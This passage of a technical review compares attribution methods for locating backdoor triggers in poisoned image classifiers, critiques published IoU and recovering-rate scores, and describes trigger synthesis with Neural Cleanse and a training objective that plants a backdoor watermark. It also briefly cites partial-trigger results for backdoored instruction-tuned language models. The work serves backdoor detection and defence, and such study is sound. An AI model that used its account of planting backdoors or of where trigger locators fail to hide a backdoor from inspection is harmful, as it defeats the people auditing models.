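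Sarpong and Commey point out that the average without absolute values is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Smoothing helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. In the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes t from 2 to below 1 about 2.3% of the time, so the trigger's average gradient is 0.023, still less than a quarter of the hay's.

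### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM avoids much of this noise by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. This layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, or channels. Each one records where in the picture one learned pattern appears.

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer.
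2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per channel: w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij.
4. Add up the maps using these weights, and turn negative results into zero: L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A^k_ij).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

The map marks regions containing patterns that, on the whole, support the label. It can't be much sharper than the grid in step 1. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid, so each cell represents a square 32 pixels wide, which is more than twice the area of a 20×20 trigger.

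The table shows what this does to the IoU for a trigger in the bottom right corner if Grad-CAM marks just the corner cell.

| Network | Image width | Last grid | Cell width | Trigger | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 7×7 | 32 | 20×20 | 0.39 |
| VGG16 | 224 | 14×14 | 16 | 20×20 | 0.64 |
| AlexNet | 224 | 13×13 | about 17 | 20×20 | 0.74 |
| ResNet adapted to small images | 32 | 4×4 | 8 | 3×3 | 0.14 |
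| VGG16 | 32 | 2×2 | 16 | 3×3 | 0.04 |

Real maps vary around these values because step 5 blurs the borders between cells and a high threshold can shrink the highlighted patch. Cell size also depends on the choice of layer. VGG16 has a pooling step after its last convolution that halves the grid to 7×7, so feature maps read after that step have cells as large as ResNet-50's. An unmodified ResNet-50 would reduce a 32-pixel image to a single cell, and Grad-CAM could not locate anything. Each cell also responds to an area much wider than the square it represents, so the brightest cell may not lie directly over the trigger.

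ResNet-50's final layers partly make up for its coarse grid. After the last convolution, the network averages each feature map and feeds the averages into one linear layer, so the logit's gradient is the same in every cell of a map. If Grad-CAM explains the logit, each cell's value before Grad-CAM's final ReLU is exactly how much the logit would fall if that cell's activations were set to zero. Because these layers are linear, the gradient gives the exact effect of a finite change, and saturation can't occur.

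VGG16 and AlexNet have more layers with ReLUs after the last convolution. These layers can respond differently to the same pattern depending on where it appears, so averaging the gradients in step 3 can lose a trigger. For example, a channel that detects yellow squares might have a gradient on VGG16 of +12 in the one cell over the trigger and −0.1 in the other 195 cells. The channel's weight is the average, −0.04. Because the weight is negative, step 4 counts the detected trigger as evidence against "tench" and may erase it. HiResCAM, a variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of averaging, which would keep the trigger.

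Lin and colleagues saw such a difference. Grad-CAM's region completely covered the trigger on ResNet-50, but covered only a small area inside it on VGG16 and AlexNet. The finer grids and the averaging could both have contributed.

### What the guided rule throws away

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient by changing one step. On the way back through a ReLU, the plain gradient blocks the signal if the ReLU was off. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the signal is negative:

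- plain gradient: r_before = 1[h > 0] · r_after
- guided backpropagation: r_before = 1[h > 0] · 1[r_after > 0] · r_after

Here h is the ReLU's output, r_after is the signal from the layer above, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At every layer, the guided rule discards paths through units that count against the label.

The result is no longer the rate at which anything changes. Take a network with two identical units that cancel out:

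f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x)

The output is always 0, so the pixel x has no effect on it. The plain gradient at x = 1 is correctly 3 − 3 = 0. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives the pixel an attribution of 3, so a guided map can highlight a pixel that doesn't affect the output.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, to combine the fine detail of the first with the second's focus on the label. A pixel stands out only if it has a high value in both maps. This removes stray edges far from the trigger, but it also removes any trigger that Grad-CAM missed, even one that is sharp in the guided backpropagation map.

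### Does the map depend on the model?

A backdoored network and a clean network of the same design differ only in their weights, so a map that hardly depends on the weights can't show whether a yellow square is a trigger. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and comparing the new map with the original after each step. Their largest network, Inception v3, went through 17 steps, which together erased everything it had learned.

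When the network's weights were randomized, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM showed no change, even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization because the method multiplies by the image itself, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random. In a second test, on a network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label.

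Sixt and colleagues extended the test and found that, of the eight modified backward methods they examined, all except DeepLIFT ignored the later layers. These layers turn general features into particular labels, so a method that ignores them may produce nearly the same map for "tench" as for "harvester", which doesn't help explain why the label changed.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why a guided map can survive random weights. A picture can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per pixel, and each unit's weights as another arrow. A unit is active only if its arrow is less than 90 degrees from the picture's. The plain gradient adds the active units' arrows with positive and negative signs, so they largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the arrows with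 positive signs. These all lean towards the picture and their sideways parts cancel, so the sum points almost straight at it. Zheng, Sang and Xu proved that with one layer of enough random units, the guided map is approximately the picture itself, up to its overall brightness. Weili Nie and colleagues had proved this in 2018 under narrower assumptions.

This is worrying for triggers because a bright square with sharp edges stands out in the picture, so it might stand out in the guided map whether or not the network uses it. Part of guided backpropagation's success at finding such triggers could come from how they look, as with LIME's superpixels.

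Later work has weakened the case against guided backpropagation, though. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test is unfair when the object fills the picture, because a good map and a map from a random network should then both show the object. They built tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, each image joined photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. In their example, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for an ordinary trained network that had not learned the task.

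This is much closer to the backdoor case, where the label depends on a small patch rather than the rest of the picture. It suggests that guided maps carry some information about which part the network uses, but the examples were few, and both halves were photographs full of edges. A direct check would run guided backpropagation on the same stamped picture with a backdoored network and a clean one. If both maps highlight the square equally, the highlighting is not evidence of a backdoor.

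Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. Two maps of unrelated random noise have almost no similarity, so a useless method that produces only noise gets an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy and benefit from this. Random upper layers also still tend to respond most to whatever strongly activated the trained layers below, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. When the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided maps were clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at picking patches whose blurring lowered the output. They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights, but can't rank methods that do.

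Adebayo and colleagues found "no change" for guided backpropagation, which is still a bad result if the test is read as pass-or-fail. Later work has tried to repair the test. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes one version that averages out the noise and another that measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the paths that the backward signal takes through the network instead of the finished maps. These paths can differ between a trained and a randomised network even when the maps look alike, so the heatmap loses some of what the backward pass computes.

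### Where gradients have the advantage

The plain gradient gives every pixel its own score, so in principle it can highlight only the nine pixels of a 3×3 trigger. Occlusion can do this only with a window that small. The gradient method uses no window, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the trigger's size.

The trigger's position also matters less. Gradient methods have no grid or stride for the trigger to line up with, so they give similar results for a trigger at pixel 100 and one at pixel 110. Grad-CAM is an exception because its cells form a fixed grid, like feature ablation's but with softer borders.

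Finally, the plain gradient is computed on the unaltered suspicious picture. Occlusion and LIME mask parts of the picture, while integrated gradients fades it, and the backdoor may behave differently on these altered versions. The plain gradient avoids this problem, but it can't show what the network would do without the trigger.

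## What did the first direct comparison find?

Lin and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of forward and backward attribution methods on backdoored networks. They concluded that forward methods do better on small triggers and that LIME was the only one of the seven methods that could reveal a whole trigger. Their tables support this when methods are scored by how often removing the highlighted region restores the correct label. But the two families do equally well on small triggers when scored by how closely the region matches the trigger, and LIME ranks second to last on that measure across all the networks in the study.

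### Thirty-six backdoored networks

The study compared four backward methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM) with three forward ones (occlusion, feature ablation and LIME). The researchers took VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet models pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on batches in which a fixed share of the images carried a trigger and its target label.

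Half of the 36 networks have one trigger, which is a grey square, and one target label. These 18 networks combine the three designs with three trigger sizes (20×20, 40×40 and 60×60 pixels) and two placements, the bottom right corner or a random position. The other 18 have eight triggers each, and each trigger has its own target label. The eight triggers differ in colour in six of these networks, in texture in another six, and in shape in the last six. Each test picture contains only one trigger.

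The backdoors worked well in the single-target networks, where the trigger produced the target label on 82% to 100% of pictures. They were less reliable in the eight-target networks, and in one AlexNet the triggers worked only 36% of the time. The backdoors also lowered AlexNet's accuracy on clean pictures from 57% to between 41% and 50%, so a customer who knew the original figure might have noticed.

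Lin and colleagues drew 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and kept only those on which the trigger changed a correct label to a wrong one. This filter matters because a photograph that the network mislabels even without the trigger can't return to its true label, however well a method locates the trigger. The filter probably left well under 100 for most networks, but they don't report the numbers.

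### From a map to a box

An attribution map has a value at every pixel, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding which region it highlights. They used Canny edge detection, a standard way to find outlines in a picture, and applied it to the map:

1. Blur the map slightly to remove noise.
2. Measure how steeply the values change at each pixel, and keep only the steepest point across each edge.
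3. Keep the strong edges, along with any weaker edges connected to them.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the remaining edges.

The rectangle from step 4 is the detected region. Ya and colleagues criticise the original procedure for first cutting each map off at a fixed threshold.

A single stray spot can make the box much larger. Suppose a map highlights a 20×20 trigger in the bottom right corner perfectly, but also has a small bright spot 100 pixels further up and 100 pixels further left. The box has to contain both, so it grows to about 120×120 pixels. Only 400 of its 14,400 pixels belong to the trigger, which gives an IoU of about 0.03.

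### Three scores for one box

Lin and colleagues computed the IoU between the detected box and a box around the true trigger. They also tested what happens when the detected region disappears. If B is 1 inside the detected box and 0 outside, x′ is the stamped picture and x is the clean one, the recovered picture is

x̂ = (1 − B)·x′ + B·x

The recovering rate is the share of recovered pictures that the network labels correctly:

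RR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x̂_i) = y_i]

Here N is the number of pictures, f is the backdoored network's label, and y_i is the true label of picture i. A high rate means the box usually covers the part of the trigger that the backdoor depends on.

The third score, recovering difference, measures how much of the picture still differs from the clean photograph:

RD = (1/N) Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖₀ / ‖x_i‖₀

The symbol ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero values. In their 2020 preprint, Lin and colleagues describe this as the number of "uncovered pixels" after the repair, so lower is better. Because the stamped and clean pictures differ only under the trigger, the count includes only leftover trigger pixels.

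These scores differ greatly between a box that is too large and one that is too small. The table shows four possible boxes for a 20×20 trigger in the middle of a 224×224 picture.

| Detected box | IoU | Trigger pixels left | Recovering difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the trigger | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 18×18, centred inside the trigger | 0.81 | 76 | 0.0015 |
| 40×40, centred on the trigger | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
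| The whole picture | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |

A box around the whole picture always restores the correct label, because the recovered picture is the clean photograph. It gets a perfect recovering rate and a perfect recovering difference without locating the trigger. The 18×18 box locates the trigger far better, but it leaves out a thin frame of trigger pixels that might keep the backdoor working. Comparing the scores helps to separate the two errors, because a low IoU with a low recovering difference suggests that the box is too large.

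Recovering difference also depends on trigger size, because it divides the number of leftover pixels by the size of the picture, not the size of the trigger. A method that misses half of every trigger would score about 0.004 on a 20×20 trigger and 0.036 on a 60×60 one. Lin and colleagues found that the score rose with trigger size and took this as evidence that the methods are not effective at detecting large triggers, but it would rise even if the methods did equally well on triggers of every size.

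### Small triggers

Six of the single-target networks have a 20×20 trigger. Averaging the published results for these six gives the following figures.

| Method | Family | IoU | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | backward | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | backward | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Occlusion | forward | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Plain gradients | backward | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| LIME | forward | 0.44 | 0.94 |
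| Feature ablation | forward | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | backward | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Guided backpropagation ranks first by IoU and LIME ranks fifth, but LIME is clearly first by recovering rate. The forward and backward methods have the same average IoU, 0.42, but the average recovering rate is 0.85 for the forward methods and 0.75 for the backward ones. The claim that forward methods do better on small triggers therefore depends on the recovering rate.

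It also depends mostly on LIME. Without LIME, the forward average falls to 0.81, and occlusion and feature ablation score about the same as guided backpropagation. If 70 pictures per network passed the filter, a rate of 0.80 over six networks would have a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.82 could easily be chance. LIME's 0.94 is well outside that margin.

The same split appears in the individual networks. A backward method had the highest IoU on five of the six. LIME had the highest recovering rate on four. On the other two networks, both with the trigger in the corner, a backward method had the highest rate (Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and plain gradients on AlexNet). Neither occlusion nor feature ablation had the highest recovering rate on any network with a small trigger.

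Grad-CAM's results differed greatly between networks, but its low IoU doesn't show this. On ResNet-50, its IoU was only 0.16 and 0.17 with small triggers, but its recovering rates were 1.00 and 0.97. A box that covers the whole trigger with an IoU of 0.16 contains about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50×50 square, as one would expect from a map with cells 32 pixels wide. The coarse grid matters less for large triggers, and Grad-CAM reached an IoU of 0.74 on ResNet-50 with a 60×60 trigger in the corner.

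On AlexNet with a small trigger at random positions, Grad-CAM missed the trigger almost completely, with an IoU of 0.02. Guided backpropagation scored 0.53 on the same network, but guided Grad-CAM scored only 0.08 because multiplying the two maps erased a trigger that guided backpropagation could find on its own. This case was an exception, since guided Grad-CAM had the highest average IoU over all 36 networks, 0.52, against 0.49 for guided backpropagation and 0.30 for Grad-CAM.

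### LIME usually covers the trigger but seldom outlines it

LIME's best results were on the eight-target networks. It had the highest recovering rate on 14 of the 18, tying with occlusion on five of those. Its average rate was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for occlusion, 0.82 for feature ablation, and 0.78 for plain gradients, the best backward method. Lin and colleagues' table shows a perfect rate for LIME on 10 of the 18 networks, although they write that it recovered every picture for "almost all models".

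LIME's average IoU on the same networks was only 0.34, lower than every method except Grad-CAM. Because its recovering rate was near 1, the low IoU suggests that its boxes contained the trigger and a good deal of the surrounding area. Lin and colleagues briefly offer a similar explanation, saying that LIME sometimes "may completely excavate the trigger region".

How well LIME's box fits depends strongly on what the trigger looks like, as the average IoU for each kind of trigger shows.

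| Method | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

LIME's score is more than two thirds lower on shapes than on coloured squares, while the other methods' scores change little. LIME's superpixels would explain this, since they tend to follow the outline of a plain square but may split a textured patch or join parts of a shape to the background. LIME's recovering rate barely reflects the drop, averaging 0.98 on colours, 1.00 on textures and 0.93 on shapes.

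Because IoU can't be negative, LIME's average of 0.44 on small single-target triggers means that at most 44% of its boxes can have been perfect, with each network weighted equally. This limits how broadly to read the paper's statement that LIME "often" detects the whole trigger with an IoU of one. LIME is therefore a good choice for removing a small trigger when losing some of the picture around it is acceptable, but it is less useful for finding the trigger's exact shape.

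### Large triggers and random positions

LIME's advantage disappeared as the trigger grew. On the single-target networks, its average recovering rate fell from 0.94 with 20×20 triggers to 0.84 with 40×40 and 0.67 with 60×60. Plain gradients averaged about 0.74 at all three sizes and had the best average at 60×60. LIME didn't have the highest recovering rate on any of the six networks with 60×60 triggers.

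The next table separates the two placements. Each figure is the average recovering rate over VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet.

| Method | Corner 20×20 | Corner 40×40 | Corner 60×60 | Random 20×20 | Random 40×40 | Random 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Feature ablation | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
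| Plain gradients | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Feature ablation was the best method for small triggers in the corner but tied for last when the same triggers appeared at random positions. Occlusion performed poorly on large triggers at random positions. When a 60×60 trigger moved from the corner to random positions, occlusion's IoU on VGG16 fell from 0.54 to 0.10 and its recovering rate fell from 0.45 to 0.09. On ResNet-50, the IoU fell from 0.54 to 0.11 and the recovering rate from 0.92 to 0.15.

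Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to the poor fit between a fixed grid and a moving trigger. This explains part of the loss for small triggers, but it can't easily explain an IoU of 0.10 for a large one. If a 60×60-pixel trigger is misaligned with a grid of 20-pixel cells by 10 pixels in each direction, a box around all the cells it touches would be 80×80 pixels and would still have an IoU of 0.56.

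Redundancy may be the bigger problem. If any part of a large square is enough to activate the backdoor, the map may be blank over the trigger and brightest somewhere else. Networks trained on a moving trigger may be more likely to respond to just part of it than networks trained with the trigger always in one corner, but the study didn't test this.

Which family had the higher IoU depended largely on where the trigger was placed. A backward method had the highest IoU on 17 of the 18 networks with randomly placed triggers. On the other one, a ResNet-50 with a 20×20 trigger, occlusion scored highest at 0.68, so it doesn't always fail when the trigger moves. With corner triggers, a forward method had the highest IoU on 12 of 18 networks.

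The forward methods may have succeeded in the corner partly because the picture's edges cut off some of the area they would otherwise mark. Suppose a method marks a box that extends 10 pixels past a 20×20 trigger on every side. In the middle of the picture, the box is 40×40 and the IoU is 0.25. In the corner, the picture's edges cut it off on two sides, so the box is only 30×30 and the IoU is 0.44. This would help any method that marks whole regions, and in the single-target results, the three forward methods and Grad-CAM all had a higher average IoU in the corner. The other three backward methods did better at random positions, which this effect doesn't explain.

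The performance of plain gradients also depends heavily on the network. With corner triggers on VGG16, the highlighted regions followed only the trigger's edges, and the recovering rate fell from 0.73 to 0.45 to 0.24 as the trigger grew. With randomly placed triggers on AlexNet, the rate rose with trigger size, from 0.88 to 0.94 to 0.98. Lin and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every network, and their results support this more firmly than a ranking of forward and backward methods.

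### Why a nearly perfect box can fail

In Lin and colleagues' AlexNet example, the box was nearly perfect, but the few trigger pixels outside it were enough to keep the wrong label in place. This isn't surprising, because the network is trained on whole triggers with the target label and clean pictures with their true labels. It is never trained on part of a trigger with a true label, so it has no examples that would teach it to ignore a fragment. A thin strip along the trigger's border may also keep the sharp change in colour that the network learned to detect.

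The proportion of a trigger needed to activate a backdoor varies a good deal. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that using one word of a three-word trigger cut the success rate from 99% to 21%. They contrast this with image networks, where earlier researchers had found partial triggers quite effective. But image backdoors can be sensitive to the trigger's position. In an experiment in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), moving a trigger by two or three pixels cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%.

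The recovering rate therefore depends on how much of the trigger the network needs, as well as on the quality of the map. A poor box that removes only one corner of the trigger may restore the label if the network needs the whole trigger, while an excellent box may fail if a few leftover pixels are enough to activate the backdoor. Guided backpropagation had almost the same IoU for large corner triggers on VGG16 (0.28) and ResNet-50 (0.29), but its recovering rates were 0.36 and 0.92. The ResNet-50 backdoor may have been more fragile, or the boxes may have been too large on ResNet-50 and too small on VGG16. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

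Leftover pixels are also a practical problem for purification, a defence that tries to remove the trigger from a suspicious picture before the network classifies it. Lin and colleagues warn that attribution methods don't locate triggers precisely enough to make this easy. *Mask and Restore* (2023) reports a similar problem with a purifier that regenerates the picture using a diffusion model. It had difficulty removing triggers completely, so attacks still often succeeded. A common test of success is still whether the network returns to the true label, and *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses this test to evaluate a newer purification method.

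### Settings, sizes and sample counts

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that settings other than the defaults might give better results. This matters most for occlusion and feature ablation, which depend on the width of the window and the number of groups, but the paper reports neither. A wider window might have improved occlusion's results on large triggers, so its failure there may be due more to the settings than to the method.

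The procedure also draws only one box per picture. With two triggers in opposite corners, even a perfect map would produce a box around nearly the whole picture. Lin and colleagues suggest using an object detector to draw several boxes instead. That would fix the scoring, but forward methods could still have trouble with two triggers. As *Beyond Small Patches* points out, if one trigger dominates, suppressing a weaker one may not change the prediction.

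The paper is inconsistent about the size of the triggers in the eight-target networks, giving 60×60 pixels in its description of the trigger patterns and 20×20 in its discussion of recovering difference. The instructions for the code published by yslin013 allow 20, 40 or 60 for every kind of trigger, so they don't show which size was used. The results suggest 20×20. LIME's recovering rate of 0.97 on these networks is close to its 0.94 on small single-target triggers and far from its 0.67 on large ones, and occlusion and feature ablation show the same pattern. If the triggers were 20×20, LIME's success in 14 of 18 networks is further evidence about small triggers only.

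There is also only one trained model for each combination of network, trigger and placement, so differences between neighbouring rows could come from random variation between training runs. This might be why occlusion did worse on 40×40 corner triggers than on 60×60 ones.

Two rows of the eight-target results seem to be based on very few pictures. For VGG16 with randomly placed shapes, all seven recovering rates are multiples of a quarter (0.25, 0.75 or 1.00). For ResNet-50 with the same kind of trigger, they are rounded multiples of a seventh (0.14, 0.43, 0.86 or 1.00). The rows were probably calculated from only four and seven pictures, respectively, although the paper doesn't say so. LIME failed to get the highest recovering rate on four networks, including these two, where it would have fallen short by a single picture. The highest IoU in the eight-target results, 0.75 for guided backpropagation,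 is in the VGG16 row and so probably also comes from only four pictures.

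## Does the scoring rule decide which family wins?

Lin and colleagues' IoU scores depend on the rule that turns an attribution map into a box. When Ya and colleagues changed this rule and reran the same seven methods, LIME rose from joint last place to first. Occlusion and feature ablation ranked ahead of the gradient methods under both rules, though only narrowly under the old one. In these experiments, the scoring rule affected LIME's rank and the size of the gap between the families more than it affected which family led.

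The researchers trained eight backdoored ResNet-18s, which are smaller versions of ResNet-50. They trained four on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and four on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. For each dataset, the trigger was a small white square in two networks and a compass-like pattern in the other two, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. Each score is an average over 100 test pictures.

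### Three corrections

The old procedure ignored the sign of the gradient for only some methods, while Ya and colleagues ignore it for all of them. The sign depends on the trigger's colour. If a backdoor responds to a black pixel, brightening it makes the target label less likely, so the pixel's gradient is negative. Ranking pixels by signed value would then put one of the most important pixels last.

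Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found a similar fault in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. That test deletes the pixels with the highest attributions, so pixels with strongly negative attributions remain. Many of them carry information about the class, and the retrained network learns to use it. When Cai and colleagues deleted the pixels with the largest attributions, positive or negative, accuracy fell 6% below the level after random deletion, as it should fall below that level in a working test.

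The other two corrections concern the highlighted region. Lin and colleagues kept every pixel above a fixed threshold and drew a box around the edges of what remained. Ya and colleagues instead keep the M highest-scoring pixels, where M is the number of pixels in the trigger, and compare those pixels directly with the trigger.

In an invented example, a 6×6-pixel picture has a 2×2 trigger in the bottom right corner. The map gives each trigger pixel 0.9, one stray pixel in the top left corner 0.4, and every other pixel 0. The map for a second picture halves these values, giving each trigger pixel 0.45 and the stray pixel 0.2. Both maps rank the four trigger pixels first, so both are correct.

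| Rule | IoU, first map | IoU, half-strength map |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.3, then a box | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Threshold of 0.5, then a box | 1.00 | 0 |
| Four highest pixels, no box | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lower threshold keeps the stray pixel in the first map, so the box expands to fill the picture. The higher one removes everything from the second map. Ya and colleagues consider the fixed threshold the most damaging of the three faults, but they change all three settings at once, so how much each contributes is unknown.

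Under the new rule, the marked region always has as many pixels as the trigger. The IoU therefore depends only on k, the number of trigger pixels among those marked:

IoU = k / (2M − k)

For a nine-pixel trigger, finding three of the pixels gives 0.20, six gives 0.50 and eight gives 0.80.

### LIME moves from last to first

For the square in the corner on CIFAR-10, LIME's IoU rose from 0.002 to 0.979 and occlusion's from 0.437 to 0.885, while the plain gradient's fell from 0.306 to 0.212. The next table gives the average IoU over all eight networks and the average rank on each dataset. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

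| Method | IoU, old | IoU, new | CIFAR-10 rank, old | CIFAR-10 rank, new | GTSRB rank, old | GTSRB rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.96 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 6.50 | 1.25 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 0.37 | 0.56 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Plain gradients | 0.25 | 0.24 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.29 | 0.24 | 3.00 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
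| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.23 | 3.25 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.00 | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |

With the networks unchanged, the forward methods' average IoU rose from 0.28 to 0.76, while the backward methods' fell from 0.21 to 0.18. The forward methods' lead therefore grew from 0.07 to 0.58.

An oversized box can't explain LIME's old score of 0.002, because even a box around the whole picture would contain the nine trigger pixels and score 9/1,024, or 0.009. So at most about a quarter of the boxes can have contained the whole trigger. For the other pictures, the procedure must have drawn no box or put it in the wrong place. Yet LIME's nine highest-scoring pixels were nearly always the trigger itself, so the low score was due to the scoring procedure.

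The plain gradient's score of 0.212 is also better than it looks, because it corresponds to finding roughly three of the nine trigger pixels. Nine pixels picked at random from the picture would include a trigger pixel less than one time in ten. An analyst might well notice the correct corner from such a map, even though the map does not outline the trigger.

Ya and colleagues argue that the new rule is more faithful because it ranks the methods in nearly the same order on both datasets. The plain gradient, for example, had an average rank of 5.25 on CIFAR-10 and 2.75 on GTSRB under the old rule, but 4.75 and 4.50 under the new one. This is a weak argument because the old rule was just as consistent about LIME, ranking it joint last on both datasets. A better argument is that the old rule can give a correct explanation a score of zero, as the invented map shows. A researcher who wanted LIME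 to win or lose could have chosen the rule that gave that result, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that people can exploit this kind of freedom.

### Other patterns also activate the backdoor

A better scoring rule doesn't help if the trigger mask is the wrong ground truth. To find out what else the networks respond to, Ya and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for a trigger without knowing the original. It starts from a random mask and pattern, stamps them on clean pictures, and adjusts both to make the target label more likely while keeping the mask small. They ran it 1,000 times from different starting points.

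For the network with the square in the corner, all 1,000 patterns were effective on both datasets, meaning that their loss was less than 1.5 times the original trigger's. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the target label. In an effect called trigger generalisation, many patterns far from the original trigger had a lower loss, so they activated the backdoor more reliably than the pattern the network was trained on.

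It was much stronger on CIFAR-10, where only 42% of the patterns overlapped the original trigger with an IoU above 0.3. On GTSRB, 87% had an IoU above the threshold, but the threshold was lower, at 0.18.

Earlier and later work agrees that backdoors generalise beyond the original trigger. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes a way to build alternative triggers with human help, including for high-resolution pictures, and reports that they succeed about as often as the original or more often. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that alternative triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training. They also point out that a pattern can produce the target label without using the backdoor. It may instead exploit an ordinary weakness of the network, just as a slightly altered picture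 of a cat can be classified as a dog by a network nobody has tampered with. Ya and colleagues admit that they treat the two cases alike and that telling them apart may be impossible.

The mask can still be right for a picture with a white square in the bottom right corner even if a different trigger works in the top left, because that other trigger isn't in the picture and the network's label changed only when the square was added. But the 1,000 patterns suggest that the network learned a looser rule than "a white 3×3 square in this corner". If the rule needs only a few white pixels, the mask is too big.

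Ya and colleagues then stamped pictures with three of the synthesised triggers per dataset and scored the seven methods again. LIME's IoU fell to between 0.07 and 0.34. Occlusion or feature ablation scored highest on five of the six triggers. On the sixth, LIME scored highest with an IoU of only 0.07, so no method really found the trigger.

The researchers conclude that ordinary backdoors give unreliable rankings. That may be right, but the synthesised triggers also look different: Neural Cleanse tends to produce irregular scatters of coloured pixels, which no superpixel is likely to fit. On GTSRB, the plain gradient's average IoU stayed at 0.21 with the synthesised triggers, while LIME's dropped from 0.94 to 0.32. If the only problem were that the mask had become a less accurate ground truth, the gradient's score would probably have fallen too, so LIME may be bad at locating irregular triggers.

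### Training a network to accept only one trigger

Ya and colleagues changed how the network learns the backdoor to make the ground truth more reliable. Their method, the generalization-limited backdoor watermark, alternates between searching for the strongest alternative trigger and training the network not to respond to it.

In the search step, the network stays fixed, and the program looks for a mask m′ and a pattern t′ that minimise

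L(f((1 − m′)·x + m′·t′), y_t) + μ|m′|

while overlapping no more than 5% of the original trigger. L is the loss, y_t is the target label, |m′| is the size of the mask, and μ sets the penalty for size. In the training step, the program keeps the alternative trigger fixed and adjusts the network's weights to minimise

L(f(x), y) + L(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), y_t) + L(f((1 − m′)·x + m′·t′), y)

Here y is the picture's true label, and m and t are the original trigger's mask and pattern. The first term keeps the network accurate on clean pictures, the second plants the backdoor, and the third trains the network to give the true label when the alternative trigger is present. This is a min-max problem because training minimises the harm from the worst trigger that the search can find.

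The search can easily return a useless candidate, so the program checks each one:

1. If the mask is more than twice the original's size, raise μ and search again.
2. If the mask is less than 0.6 times the original's size and its loss is higher, lower μ and search again.
3. If the loss is more than 1.8 times the original's, discard the candidate.
4. If the candidate overlaps the original too much, search again with the original's location ruled out at the start.

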